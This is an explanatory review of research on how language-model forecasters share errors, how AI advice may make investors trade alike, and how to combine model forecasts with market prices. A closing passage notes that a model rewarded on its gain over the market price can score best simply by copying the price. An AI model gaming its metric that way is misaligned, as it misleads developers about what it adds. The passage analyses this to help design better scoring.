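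Mixing models does not always help. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that combining five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used only one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tested was significantly better than a team of only the most accurate model. When one model is clearly better than the rest, including weaker models may add more error than useful disagreement.

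A program can learn from past questions how much weight to give each model, instead of counting them all equally. Douven tried this with 15 models and 254 questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The models saw no price and could not search the web. Douven trained two programs on the 160 older questions and tested them on the other 94, which had resolved after every model's training data ended, so in theory no model could have memorised the answers.

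| Method | Brier score on the 94 new questions |
|---|---|
| Plain average of 15 models | 0.313 |
| Small neural network | 0.264 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |

Both programs beat every individual model. The logistic regression, which adds up weighted forecasts and converts the total into a probability, tended to give larger weights to models whose errors were less correlated with the others' (rank correlation 0.48). The weights were almost unrelated to the models' accuracy (−0.08). Nine of the 15 models had negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

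Douven concludes that the programs gain accuracy from differences in the models' errors. This may be true, but the plain average did worse than always answering 50%, so any method that made the forecasts less extreme would have helped a lot. Douven also tested a formula that uses only the difference between Gemini Pro's and Claude Haiku's forecasts, and it scored 0.243. Its forecasts always fall between 27% and 73%, and this limited range alone might explain much of its success. The correlation of 0.48 is also not statistically significant with only 15 models.

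The commercial models' lead over small local ones seems to have come largely from having seen outcomes in training, which is another weakness they share. On a set that combined the 160 older questions with 48 of the new ones, an average of five small local models had a Brier score 36% higher (worse) than an average of ten commercial models. On the 94 new questions alone, the gap fell to 9%. Models that remember the same outcomes will look accurate and similar on old questions, but this is little guide to how they will forecast new ones.

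### Whether newer models are more alike

More accurate models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this even after accounting for company and architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected between two accurate but independent models. Since newer models are usually more accurate, this suggests that models' mistakes are becoming more alike.

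Part of the pattern may come from the tests. Accurate models get the easy questions right, so their remaining mistakes are concentrated on unusually misleading questions. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will both give the correct answer, and this will count as a shared mistake.

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 and found that how much their answers converged depended on the task. For requests to list unusual uses of everyday objects, the average difference in meaning between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. For a broader set of open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues could not determine how much of the convergence came from distillation or shared training data.

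Qiu and colleagues also found that the difference in overall meaning between models' answers fell by 10% between 2024 and 2026. But when they compared answers sentence by sentence, the difference grew by 10%. Models became less alike on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. Over the same period, each model's answers became more repetitive on most measures. Asking a different model may therefore add more than it used to, and asking the same model again may add less.

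Researchers disagree even about how similar models' answers are to begin with. Jiang and colleagues (2025) described language models as an "Artificial Hivemind" because their answers to open-ended questions were so alike. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that Jiang and colleagues compared these answers with answers to unrelated questions, which naturally have less in common than answers to the same question. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that the published evidence fails to show that models lack diversity, not that models are diverse.

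These studies examined test answers and creative writing, so they don't show whether forecasting errors are becoming more alike. Forecasts should become more similar as models improve, because they all approach the same true probability. It would be worrying, however, if newer models more often missed that probability in the same direction. Measuring this would require forecasts from several generations of models on the same new questions.

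## Evidence from human forecasters, analysts and investors who use AI

The mistakes that language models share matter more if people adopt them. Suppose 10,000 small investors each flip a coin to decide whether to buy or sell a share. Purchases and sales nearly cancel, and one side typically leads by about 100 orders. Now suppose 500 of them instead ask the same chatbot, get the same answer and follow it. Their orders all fall on one side, and they far outnumber the typical lead among the other 9,500 investors. This is spurious herding, because none of the 500 watched another investor, but the price moves much as it would if they had copied each other.

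To show that this happens, a study has to show that using AI makes people's forecasts or trades more alike than they would otherwise have been, not just that people use AI. Forecasts and trades also become more alike when people all learn the same true facts.

### Metaculus forecasts before and after ChatGPT

Spiro, who measured the correlated errors of three models, also looked for the models' influence on people. For each of 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, Spiro compared the community's last forecast before 1 November with its first forecast after 1 February 2023.

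The community's forecasts had shifted in the direction of the models' answers (a correlation of 0.20, *p* = 0.007). But people and models could both have been approaching the truth, so Spiro separated the two influences with a regression:

change in forecast = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × (outcome − old forecast) + *β*₂ × (model's forecast − old forecast)

The pull towards the outcome, *β*₁, was 0.061 and clearly significant. The pull towards the models, *β*₂, was 0.023 and not significant (*p* = 0.36). If a model's forecast was 20 points above the community's old one, a pull of 0.023 would raise the community's forecast by about half a point. The 95% confidence interval runs from half a point away from the model to about 1.5 points towards it.

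The result is therefore evidence against a large influence but not a small one. If the true pull were 0.023, a study of this size would detect it only 23% of the time. Spiro estimates that about 500 questions would be enough, but this looks too low because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. Reaching the usual 80% chance of detection would take about 1,300 questions.

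The timing is a bigger problem, because in February 2023 ChatGPT was two months old and none of the three models in the comparison was available yet. The test could detect an influence only if the first version of ChatGPT leaned the same way as these later models. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to a chatbot, since the community was far more accurate than any of the three models. Because the community forecast is a median, a few people copying an AI would barely move it.

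In the next study, Spiro tested whether people's errors came to follow the same pattern across subjects as the models'. The table shows average errors in percentage points, and a positive number means forecasts were too high.

| Subject | Questions before / after ChatGPT | Models | People before | People after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 / 11 | +7.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Geopolitics | 90 / 19 | +7.4 | +6.8 | −6.5 |
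| Health | 34 / 6 | +12.1 | −1.6 | +16.8 |
| Society | 31 / 15 | +16.7 | +13.3 | +2.7 |
| Technology | 16 / 8 | +24.9 | +25.0 | −8.1 |

After ChatGPT, people's errors became less like the models', and the correlation between the two fell from 0.87 to −0.28. Spiro suggests that forecasters who knew the technology well may have learned to correct for AI overconfidence.

However, five subject areas are too few to conclude much from. Spiro tested the change and found that it could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.92). Most of the change comes from technology. Without technology, the correlation falls only from 0.55 to 0.41, and the technology figure for the later period is based on eight questions.

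Both studies track the community's combined forecast but don't measure whether individual forecasts moved closer together, which would be the most direct sign that forecasters were taking similar advice.

### Trading while ChatGPT is down

An outage is a better experiment than a launch because access disappears suddenly and returns soon afterwards. Xiaoxue He (*When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, 2026) studied 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with US trading hours. They lasted 16 to 390 minutes, with an average of 101.

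The study uses a matched-window design, which compares a stock's trading in a five-minute interval on the day of an outage with its trading in the same interval on the five previous trading days. This controls for lasting differences between companies and for the way trading usually varies over the day. The data cover 2,340 stocks and about 1.6 million five-minute intervals. Small investors' trades are recognisable because brokers often fill them away from the exchanges, at a fraction of a cent better than the public price.

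| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Retail trading volume | −5.6% |
| Number of retail trades | −6.3% |
| Share of returns explained by the strongest common movement, within industries | from 20.8% to 14.1% |
| The same, across the whole market | from 17.0% to 11.4% |
| Effective spread, a measure of trading costs | −4.4% |
| Price impact of a trade | −15% |
| Volatility specific to one company | −12.1% |
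| Volatility shared by an industry | −20.6% |
| Volatility shared by the whole market | −27.5% |

The fall in trading suggests that some people rely on ChatGPT when they trade, although the margin of error is wide (roughly 1% to 10% for volume). Stocks also moved together less during outages, and shared volatility fell more than company-specific volatility. Three measures of disagreement among investors in the same stock rose. Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT normally acts as a "belief homogenizer", turning scattered individual mistakes into a shared one that investors cannot avoid by holding many stocks.

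The evidence that investors agree more when they have ChatGPT is indirect. The three measures of disagreement are based on trading volume, since people who agree about a stock have less reason to trade it with each other. At least one measure subtracts the market's overall volume from the stock's. If a ChatGPT outage mainly reduced trading in the most popular stocks, that measure could rise for other stocks even if nobody's opinion had changed.

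A more direct test is whether retail orders are more one-sided when ChatGPT is available, and the study found no significant difference. The balance between buying and selling fluctuated more during outages, by 0.006, possibly because investors were no longer following a common signal. But a balance also fluctuates more when it is based on fewer trades. If each order were a coin flip between buying and selling, a drop from 65 to 61 trades per interval would add about 0.004 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the reported figure uses the same scale, the drop in trading could explain most of the increase.

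The results for the whole market are also less secure than the 1.6 million observations might suggest. All stocks share the same market movements, so the relevant sample is the 21 outages and about 100 comparison windows, and one unusual week can affect the results. The outage on 20 March 2023 accounted for 200 of the 2,120 outage minutes. Its comparison days were 13, 14, 16 and 17 March, the week after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when markets were in turmoil. Volatility would probably have been lower on the 20th with or without ChatGPT. The study repeats its main tests without days of major economic announcements, but this doesn't account for a banking crisis.

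Another check uses false outage dates, each a day before the real one. As expected, it finds no significant fall in trading, but the result for the number of trades is fairly close to significance (*t* = −1.64, against −2.40 for the real outages).

### Common overreaction or better information?

If ChatGPT does make people trade alike, they could be sharing an insight or a mistake, and prices can help to show which. When they sell, the price should fall, then stay down if they know something or recover if they are overreacting.

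When ChatGPT was available, heavy retail selling was followed by falling prices for about 15 minutes and then a recovery over three to five days. During outages, the recovery disappeared. Xiaoxue He interprets this as a shared overreaction that depends on ChatGPT. The effect was weaker for companies with a lot of recent news, perhaps because ChatGPT gives more varied answers when it has more information. The overall difference between normal times and outages is only weakly significant (*t* = 1.87 after three days). It is clearer for the part of selling that recent orders and price changes do not explain (*t* = 2.79).

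Buying showed the opposite pattern. When ChatGPT was available, prices rose after heavy retail buying and did not reverse. During outages, prices tended to fall over the three days after heavy buying. By the study's own logic, ChatGPT made buying better informed. The March 2026 paper reports that outages made no significant difference for buying, but the June slides show a significant difference after three days (*t* = −2.79), clearer than the overall difference for selling. The paper concentrates on selling because people can usually sell only what they own, so they may think harder about it. That would be a reason to expect a clearer effect on selling, but not to disregard an opposite effect on buying.

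Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, also found that trading volume, price impact and volatility fell during outages, but they interpret this as a loss of informed trading. Market makers lose money to better-informed traders, so they protect themselves by moving the price further after each order. If those traders lose a useful tool, market makers need less protection, so each trade moves the price less. Lower price impact and volatility during an outage are compatible with both explanations. The researchers also found that AI-assisted trading made prices reflect more information in the long run.

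They also found that volume fell more for companies with more shares held by institutions that trade frequently, so professionals were losing ChatGPT too. This could help explain how a 5.6% fall in retail trading coincided with a 27.5% fall in market-wide volatility, but it would also mean that small investors did not cause the whole drop in volatility.

Trades can become better informed and more alike at the same time. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes a study that compared trades with *AI sentiment*, a model's judgement of whether the outlook for a company is good or bad. Retail investors' trades began to line up with this judgement almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, but did so less during outages. Short sellers, who bet on falling prices, had been trading in line with it for years. Retail investors may have gained access to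 an analysis that professionals already had, but if that analysis is wrong, more people will now make the same mistake.

The advice may also contain much of what investors already believe. In an article from CUHK Business School, one of the researchers behind a study of real user queries says that generative AI "aggregates and echoes existing market sentiment". An investor who trades on such an answer is copying the market indirectly, even if she never looks at prices.

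Nobody knows what investors asked ChatGPT during the outage studies or what it told them, but *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of how it might direct their attention. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo choose the three most informative sentences in each of 7,114 earnings announcements from 1,000 companies. Across companies, it favoured sentences that were early, easy to read, forward-looking and negative in tone. Its earnings forecasts were less accurate when it chose more negative sentences. If thousands of shareholders ask about the same announcement, the model may point them all to the same piece of bad news, which would be consistent with sellers overreacting.

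People may not notice when AI advice is poor. Li, Shen and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people often relied too heavily on AI advice, even when it contradicted human judgement. GPT's forecasts became less accurate for announcements made after its training data ended, but its confidence in them did not consistently fall, so that confidence was not a reliable warning of poor forecasts.

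CXO Advisory's *AIs Changing Markets?* summarises a study of US stocks from November 2021 to November 2023. After ChatGPT's launch, the shares of companies with a lot of available information became less volatile and easier to trade, while other shares changed little. The outages suggest the opposite effect on markets, though both studies find that companies with more information fare better. Comparing one year with the next also picks up everything else that changed, including interest rates, which is less of a problem with an outage that lasts only an hour or two.

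Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 increased the correlation between investors' holdings and made their portfolios more volatile, according to research by Even-Tov and colleagues that Xiaoxue He cites. The correlation seems to be between the different shares in a portfolio. If so, the finding is that ChatGPT helped people to diversify. That doesn't show whether it made investors less alike, because two investors can each hold a well-diversified portfolio and still own exactly the same shares.

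The outage studies lack account data, so they cannot show that the people who stopped trading were the ones who used ChatGPT, or that those people had been trading in the same direction. Both studies cover only one provider, so if some users switched to Gemini or Claude during an outage, the true effect of AI on trading is larger than the estimates. If users instead waited an hour, the studies may have measured a delay in trading.

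### When models give different advice

People who use different models get the same advice only if the models agree, and on financial news they often don't. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026), in *When Machines Disagree*, gave 133,867 headlines about US companies to models from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. Each model classified the news as good or bad for the share price over the next day, week and month, and scored it from 0 to 100.

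The models' scores for the next day had an average standard deviation of 8.4 points, about the same as if two of three models gave 50 and the third gave 65. For the next week, it was 14.6 points, as if the third had given 75. When the cinema chain AMC sold its stake in a Saudi joint venture and switched to licensing its brand, four models rated the news good for the next day and two rated it bad. For the next month, the two that had rated it bad switched to good, one of the other four switched to bad, and the remaining three gave don't-know answers.

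The differences were partly systematic. When two models disagreed about a headline, they also tended to give different reasons, citing different causes in the news. Some providers' models regularly classified news as good that others classified as bad. In forecasts for the next day and week, the models disagreed less about complicated headlines than about simple ones.

Trading volume was higher after headlines on which the models disagreed. In the paper's regression, a one-standard-deviation increase in disagreement between providers was associated with about 4.6% more trading the next day. (The paper reports 2.24%, but this is a percentage of a standard deviation, not of volume.) Retail purchases and sales both rose, with no significant change in the balance between them, as one would expect if users of different models were trading with each other instead of all trading in the same direction.

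The same increase in disagreement was followed by share returns 0.12% lower over the rest of the week and 0.33% lower over the rest of the month. Cheng, Hu and Li explain this with an old theory about stocks that are hard to bet against. Optimists can always buy, but pessimists who own no shares find it difficult to sell, so disagreement pushes the price too high and it later falls.

Ambiguous news could produce all these patterns without anyone using AI, because a headline that divides six models would probably divide human readers too. The researchers therefore also looked at what happened during ChatGPT outages. When an outage coincided with the news, the link between disagreement and returns over the rest of the week was 67% weaker. This supports a role for AI, but the size of the drop is surprising, because most outages are short and investors could have asked ChatGPT about the same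 headline later that day.

The two outage papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because users of the same model may trade more alike while users of different models trade against each other. Which effect is stronger depends on the models' market shares. ChatGPT had about 60% of US chatbot users in 2025, according to figures in Cheng, Hu and Li. Microsoft's Copilot, which also ran on an OpenAI model, had another 14%.

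### Analysts with more material and the same amount of time

Professional analysts, unlike small investors, publish their forecasts, so researchers can check them. In December 2023, the financial data company FactSet launched Mercury, an AI tool that answers questions from FactSet's databases and produces charts and presentations. Existing subscribers paid nothing extra. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025, revised September 2026) used the launch as a natural experiment, comparing reports that cited FactSet with reports that did not, before and after Mercury became available. The sample contained 46,853 report-company pairs.

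Relative to other reports, those citing FactSet changed in several ways after the launch:

- They used 26% more distinct sources.
- They covered 24% more topics.
- They used 21% more methods of analysis.
- They were more likely to appear within three days of a company's earnings announcement.
- Their earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to those of other analysts, by 0.157 standard deviations.

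An earlier version by Xue and colleagues reported larger increases (40%, 34% and 25%) and a 59% rise in forecast errors. The revised figures are smaller but show the same pattern.

Accuracy fell mainly among busy analysts, meaning those who covered many companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. Other analysts lost little or no accuracy. The reports also contained more conflicting evidence, with some signals pointing to higher earnings and others to lower. Xue and colleagues argue that AI made information easy to collect but gave analysts no more time to check and weigh it.

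To test this, they trained a *random forest*, a program that combines many decision trees, to predict earnings from the signals in the reports, the companies' accounts and analysts' recent consensus. Its accuracy did not fall after the launch, so the researchers conclude that the information was still good and that the analysts could not cope with it. This is plausible, but the program could also have stayed accurate by relying on the consensus and giving little weight to the additional material.

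It is uncertain which analysts used Mercury, because the study's data show only whether a report cites FactSet. The study also doesn't measure whether analysts' forecasts became more alike. An analyst who fell back on the old consensus would lose accuracy relative to her colleagues, but so would one who made a new mistake of her own. A better test would be whether FactSet users' forecasts for the same company moved closer together.

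Each report drew on more sources after the launch, but the share of reports citing one supplier, FactSet, rose from about 25% to nearly 50% within a year. Song's trading agents became more correlated when they retrieved the same documents, and the same could happen to analysts who put similar questions to one database.

Other studies find that AI helps professionals. *AI-powered Analysts* found that earnings forecasts were more accurate at brokerages that had invested more in AI, partly because AI reduced the effects of fatigue. This is hard to reconcile with the FactSet result, in which busy analysts did worst. The results may differ because a tool that takes over routine work frees analysts' attention, while one that supplies more evidence takes it up. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, found that during Italy's ban, Italian analysts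 used less AI and issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies.

Hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2% to 4% a year more than those that did not, after adjusting for risk, according to *Generative AI and Asset Management*. Other kinds of fund gained nothing from adopting it. The extra returns came partly from the funds' AI specialists, which suggests that skilled users got something from the models that ordinary users did not. If everyone had received and followed the same advice, it would have been hard for any of them to profit from it.

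### What financial authorities have warned of

Xiaoxue He lists five authorities that have raised the possibility that generative AI could cause herding: the European Securities and Markets Authority in 2023, the Bank for International Settlements, the Financial Stability Board and the International Monetary Fund in 2024, and the Bank of England in 2025. The concern described in the study is that many investors will use the same system, receive similar answers and trade alike, which would be spurious herding.

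Janet Yellen, then US Treasury Secretary, warned in June 2024 of "significant risks" from AI in finance. Xue and colleagues summarise three of them. Many firms could get the same advice if they depend on a few vendors. Firms that use different vendors could still make correlated errors if the models are biased. Opaque models make it hard for users such as the pension fund analyst to tell whether a forecast rests on evidence or repeats the market price.

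Cheng Qiang, a co-author of the first outage study, thinks the gains in market efficiency that his team found may have depended on relatively few people using ChatGPT (Lee, *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, an interview from August 2026). If nearly everyone relied on a single tool, he says, there would "only be one voice in the market", and the 2% who knew better might be unable to change its direction. Informed traders can normally correct a wrong price, but everyone else's orders might outweigh those of such a small minority. He says regulators worry about this too. Cheng is less worried about one tool failing, because large institutions use several. That protects them from an outage, but not from mistakes the tools share.

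## What copying does to prices, and how to combine forecasts without it

A copied forecast can mislead more people than the person who asked for it. If it feeds into the next price or average, other forecasters may copy that price or average in turn.

A simple model shows how long a mistake can then survive. Forecasters answer the same question in rounds, and the price in each round is the average of their answers. A share *c* of them repeat the last price. The rest work out the answer for themselves and are right on average, so

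next price = *c* × last price + (1 − *c*) × truth

Each round therefore multiplies the error by *c*. Suppose the rate-cut contract trades at 80 cents when the true chance of a cut is 60%, an error of 20 points.

| Share who copy | Error after one round | Error after ten rounds | Share of the error remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 points | 0.02 points | 0.1% |
| 90% | 18 points | 7 points | 35% |
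| 99% | 19.8 points | 18 points | 90% |

In this model, copying slows the correction but doesn't prevent it, as long as the independent forecasters are right on average. If they all learned from the same misleading text and their forecasts are 10 points too high, the price settles 10 points too high, whatever the share of copiers.

It also depends on the price being an average. Some forecasting platforms publish the median instead, which limits the effect of a few extreme answers. But if more than half of the forecasters repeat 80%, the median stays at exactly 80% and the error never shrinks.

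### Who pays to find out

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) describes a paradox that arises because reading a price is almost free and research is not. If the price revealed everything that informed traders knew, someone who only read the price would do as well as someone who had paid for information. Nobody would pay for information, so the price would reflect none. But then the first person to do some research could profit from it, so that situation could not last either.

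Their solution is that prices also move for reasons unrelated to information, such as random changes in supply, so reading the price reveals only part of what the informed traders know. Some traders pay for information and others rely on the price, and their numbers adjust until both groups do equally well after costs. In the case that Grossman and Stiglitz work out in full, the share of the informed traders' knowledge that reaches the price (a squared correlation) is

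1 − (exp(2 × *a* × *k*) − 1) / *n*

where *a* is the traders' aversion to risk, *k* is the cost of the information, and *n* compares the uncertainty that research can resolve with the uncertainty that nobody can. If *n* is 1 and the exponential is 1.2, the price reflects 80% of what the informed traders know. Halving the cost of research raises this to about 90%. Adding random noise makes no difference, because a noisier price makes research more profitable and more traders pay for it.

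By this logic, a wave of copying should make research more rewarding, and cheap AI research should improve prices. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the second prediction. An investor might visit a supplier and discover that orders are strong, which nobody else knows. If she also has a good AI system analysing public reports, it may already have inferred strong sales from them. Her discovery then changes her forecast less, so she trades on it less, and less of it reaches the price.

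In Shimao's calculations, the precision with which prices reveal private discoveries fell from 2.47 to 2.26 when advanced AI arrived, and then to 2.07 once investors had retrained their models on the new prices. In one example, much of the additional loss came from investors who had not bought the better AI but had retrained their old models. Investors with weak tools benefited, because the price now contained analysis they could not do themselves. In a related experiment with neural networks, wider adoption reduced the benefit of upgrading by 44%.

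These results come from simulated markets, and there is little evidence from real language models. In 50 cases, Shimao gave two OpenAI models the same private estimate of a company's earnings and the company's past share returns. The newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, moved its forecast about 6% less than GPT-5.2 did.

### Random shocks to 817 markets

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) deliberately moved prices by trading, to test how well real markets correct errors. They chose 817 markets on Manifold, where people could at the time convert their play money into charitable donations. They raised the price by 5 percentage points in a random third of the markets, lowered it by 5 points in another third, and left the rest alone. They avoided any market where this would have cost more than about $2.

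The trades opened a gap of 10 points between the raised and the lowered markets. It then closed slowly:

- After one week: 7.5 points
- After 30 days: 6.9 points
- After 60 days: 5.6 points

The feedback model does not fit this pattern. If every week had removed a quarter of the remaining gap, as the first week did, less than 1 point would have been left after 60 days. Instead, most of the correction came early, and the new price largely persisted after that.

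Rasooly and Rozzi explain this with a model in which each trader's belief is a mixture of her own view and the current price. If traders rely entirely on the price, a shock never fades. But even when the simulated traders ignored the price, only about 40% of the shock faded, because the traders disliked risk and had limited money. In the real markets, 44% of the shock had faded after 60 days, so the lasting effect does not prove that anyone was copying.

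Comparing markets gives slightly better evidence. Where traders could consult another estimate because Metaculus had the same question, prices recovered by 47% in a week, compared with 23% elsewhere. The difference is only weakly significant (*p* = 0.096), and such questions may differ in other ways. Prices also recovered faster in markets with more traders.

The markets were small, with 27 traders on average at the time of the shock. In a follow-up with 110 markets whose currency people could exchange for dollars, a gap of 8 points also shrank over six days but didn't close.

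### Why a market can survive many copiers

People who agree with a price have no reason to trade, whereas every copied forecast counts in an average. The feedback model therefore describes polls, analysts' consensus forecasts and panels of AI forecasters better than it describes an exchange. A few well-funded traders who do their own research may be enough to keep a market price accurate. Galanis cites a 2024 study of prediction markets in which informed traders were a small minority, but markets that included them forecast better. This argument doesn't hold for trend followers, who buy after a rise and push the price higher.

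Traders can also profit by correcting errors in the price. Someone who sells the rate-cut contract at 80 cents when the true chance is 60% gains 20 cents on average. But she loses money 60% of the time, and her funds are tied up until the Fed meets.

She also has to recognise the error, which can be hard. In Galanis's markets of AI traders, the starting price had no detectable effect on average, but it mattered at the very hard level, where traders had the most trouble learning from each other. He also cites an analysis of 664 experimental markets with human traders, in which prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half the private information. A market can therefore correct a misreading of a published report more easily than it can reveal what only one trader knows.

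### Counting one price ten times

Copying can also do harm when the price is right. Suppose ten models each report 70% because they all found the same market price. If the pension fund analyst starts at even odds and treats the answers as independent evidence, she multiplies her odds by 7/3 ten times. The result is about 4,784 to 1, or 99.98%, although the ten answers contain no more evidence than the price alone. If the true chance is 70%, her expected Brier score is 0.30, worse than the 0.25 she would get by saying 50%.

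A plain average would have left her at 70%. But an average is too cautious when forecasters have different evidence that points the same way, so some systems move it further from 50%. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at the investment firm Bridgewater. It runs ten search agents, has a supervising model check their disagreements, and then multiplies the logarithm of the resulting odds by √3, or about 1.73. This turns 70% into 81%.

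The correction improved accuracy on ForecastBench because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, but it would add an 11-point error if applied to ten copies of a well-calibrated price. Treating ten answers as fully independent applies the same correction with a multiplier of 10, when the right multiplier for pure copies is 1. Choosing dissimilar models helps only if they don't all read the same price.

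### Record the model's forecast before it sees the price

The simplest remedy is to ask for the model's forecast before showing it the price. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, calculated how far the best mixture of a model's forecast and an outside forecast, such as a market price, could lower the Brier score. The reduction was 0.00153 when the models answered without seeing the outside forecast and 0.00072 when they saw it first, so seeing it removed about half of what they could add. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* found no such loss on ForecastBench, but its models had almost nothing to add in the first place.

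Hiding the price from the model can make its forecast worse, which matters if the user wants only one number. On ForecastBench's market questions, Alur and colleagues' system had a Brier score of 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it, while the price alone scored 0.096. *Forecasting Future Language* found that models gave better-calibrated answers when the prompt asked them to evaluate the market's probability as a baseline, particularly when the market was uncertain. An operator can ask twice, first without the price and then with it, and save both answers. This preserves a record of what the model would have said on its own, alongside what may be the better forecast, but it requires an additional run for every question.

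Web search is the main weakness of this remedy. Alur and colleagues blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets, but a block list doesn't catch news articles that quote the odds, as articles about the Fed often do. Screening the search results helps only partly. Alur and colleagues used a language model to look for a similar leak, pages that revealed what happened after the forecast date. In a sample of 502 responses they checked by hand, the model missed 9 of 25 leaks and raised 65 false alarms.

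Turning search off would be safer, but it can make forecasts much worse. On 64 markets that were still open when the system made its forecasts, its Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. Logging every page the model reads is a reasonable compromise, since the analyst can then check whether a supposedly independent forecast of 70% came from an article about the market.

### Estimate how much weight it deserves

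Once the analyst has separate forecasts, she has to combine them. Suppose the market says 70% and the model, which has not seen the price, says 55%. Past questions can show how far to move from the first number towards the second. For each resolved question, she takes the *gap* (the model's forecast minus the price) and the *miss* (the outcome minus the price). The weight that would have minimised the Brier score is

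weight = average of (gap × miss) / average of gap²

The weight is positive if events tended to happen less often than the price implied when the model's forecast was below the price, and more often when it was above. The improvement in the Brier score is the weight squared times the average squared gap between the forecast and the price. A model that always copies the price has no gap, so its forecasts cannot improve the score.

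Alur and colleagues estimated such weights on 1,610 questions from actively traded prediction markets:

| Forecast | Brier score | Weight in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Their system | 0.126 | 0.33 |
| Market price | 0.111 | 0.67 |
| Mixture | 0.106 | – |

The system received a third of the weight even though it was less accurate than the market, because some of its errors differed from the market's. With these weights, the analyst's combined forecast would be 65%.

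The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval for the system's weight of 0.12 to 0.47. The true uncertainty may be greater because the questions come from only 322 markets, each used at five dates. On 76 easier questions from ForecastBench, the system's weight was 0.87. But its score there, 0.075, matches that of the version that was given the price, so its forecasts may already have included the market's information.

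Tiwari and colleagues found the same pattern with four weaker models that could not search the web. On 4,974 questions, the best model's Brier score was 25% higher (worse) than that of the outside forecasts, but a weighted mixture of all the sources scored 3.35% lower than the outside forecasts alone. The models' combined weight fell from 0.20 in the markets and crowds with the fewest participants to 0.03 in those with the most. The gain from mixing was close to zero on Polymarket.

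This remedy needs a track record, so Tiwari and colleagues' method leaves the outside forecast unchanged until 150 questions have resolved. When a source has few resolved questions, the method relies partly on weights estimated from all sources together. A company that replaces its model every few months may never collect enough results for the current one. The weights can also go out of date if other traders adopt similar models, because prices will then include more of the same analysis. On 1,173 later questions, the gain was similar to the earlier one, but the margin of error included zero.

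### When a model adds most

A single weight for every question hides large differences. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) had ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points between opening and closing, without giving them the price. They report a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's. A positive score means the model beat the market.

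| Point in the market's life | Models that beat the market, out of ten | Skill score of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Just after opening | 4 | +0.167 |
| 25% | 1 | +0.059 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.136 |
| 75% | 0 | −0.165 |
| Just before closing | 0 | −0.829 |

These results are for models with web search. The last row looks worse than it is because the market's Brier score is usually tiny just before closing. If the market scored 0.030 and the model 0.055, the skill score would be −0.83, even though the Brier scores differ by only 0.025.

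The models also did best against the market when it was undecided. Seven of the ten beat it when the price was between 40 and 60 cents, but none did when the price was below 10 or above 90. When Claude disagreed with the market by more than 20 points, its forecast was better in 81% of the 68 cases where the market was undecided, but in only 20% of the 81 cases where the market was nearly certain.

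These findings suggest giving a model more weight in new, thinly traded or undecided markets, and very little in a busy market close to its deadline. But the evidence is rough. Lee and colleagues report no margins of error, and 73% of the markets resolved No, which favours any model that tends to predict No. Their search tool filtered pages by date, which would not hide an older article that quoted the odds.

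Search improved every model's overall score, but on political questions GPT-5.2 almost matched the market without search (−0.005) and did far worse with it (−0.484). An analyst who wants different rules for politics and sport, or for early and late forecasts, needs enough resolved questions in each group to estimate those rules.

### Score what the model adds

A forecaster's gain over the price, meaning the market's Brier score minus its own, can rank a copier above a more useful forecaster. A perfect copier gains exactly zero, while Alur and colleagues' system gained −0.015 on the actively traded markets, even though mixing it with the price improved the forecast. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* shows that, on a shared set of questions, the gain ranks models in the same order as their Brier scores, because it subtracts each score from the same number. If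 a developer rewards this gain, a model that cannot beat the market still scores best by copying it.

A better test is whether adding the model's forecast to the price improves the combined forecast. A model that copies the price scores zero, and the Bridgewater system scores about 0.005. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* uses a logarithmic version of this test. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, adding a typical model's forecast raised the probability assigned to the actual outcome by about 0.1%. Adding superforecasters' forecasts raised it by about 9%, but that figure comes from one round of 56 questions. The paper's publisher, Vaticinus, also builds forecasting systems.

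The test works better for groups than for individual models. When the researchers split the questions in half at random, the models ranked in nearly the same order by Brier score on both halves (a correlation of 0.87). The correlation for the information each model added was only 0.09. A company could use the test to decide whether to consult models at all, but would need far more data to choose between two of them. All the models also have to answer the same questions, or a forecaster could look good by choosing only those where the price is likely to be wrong.

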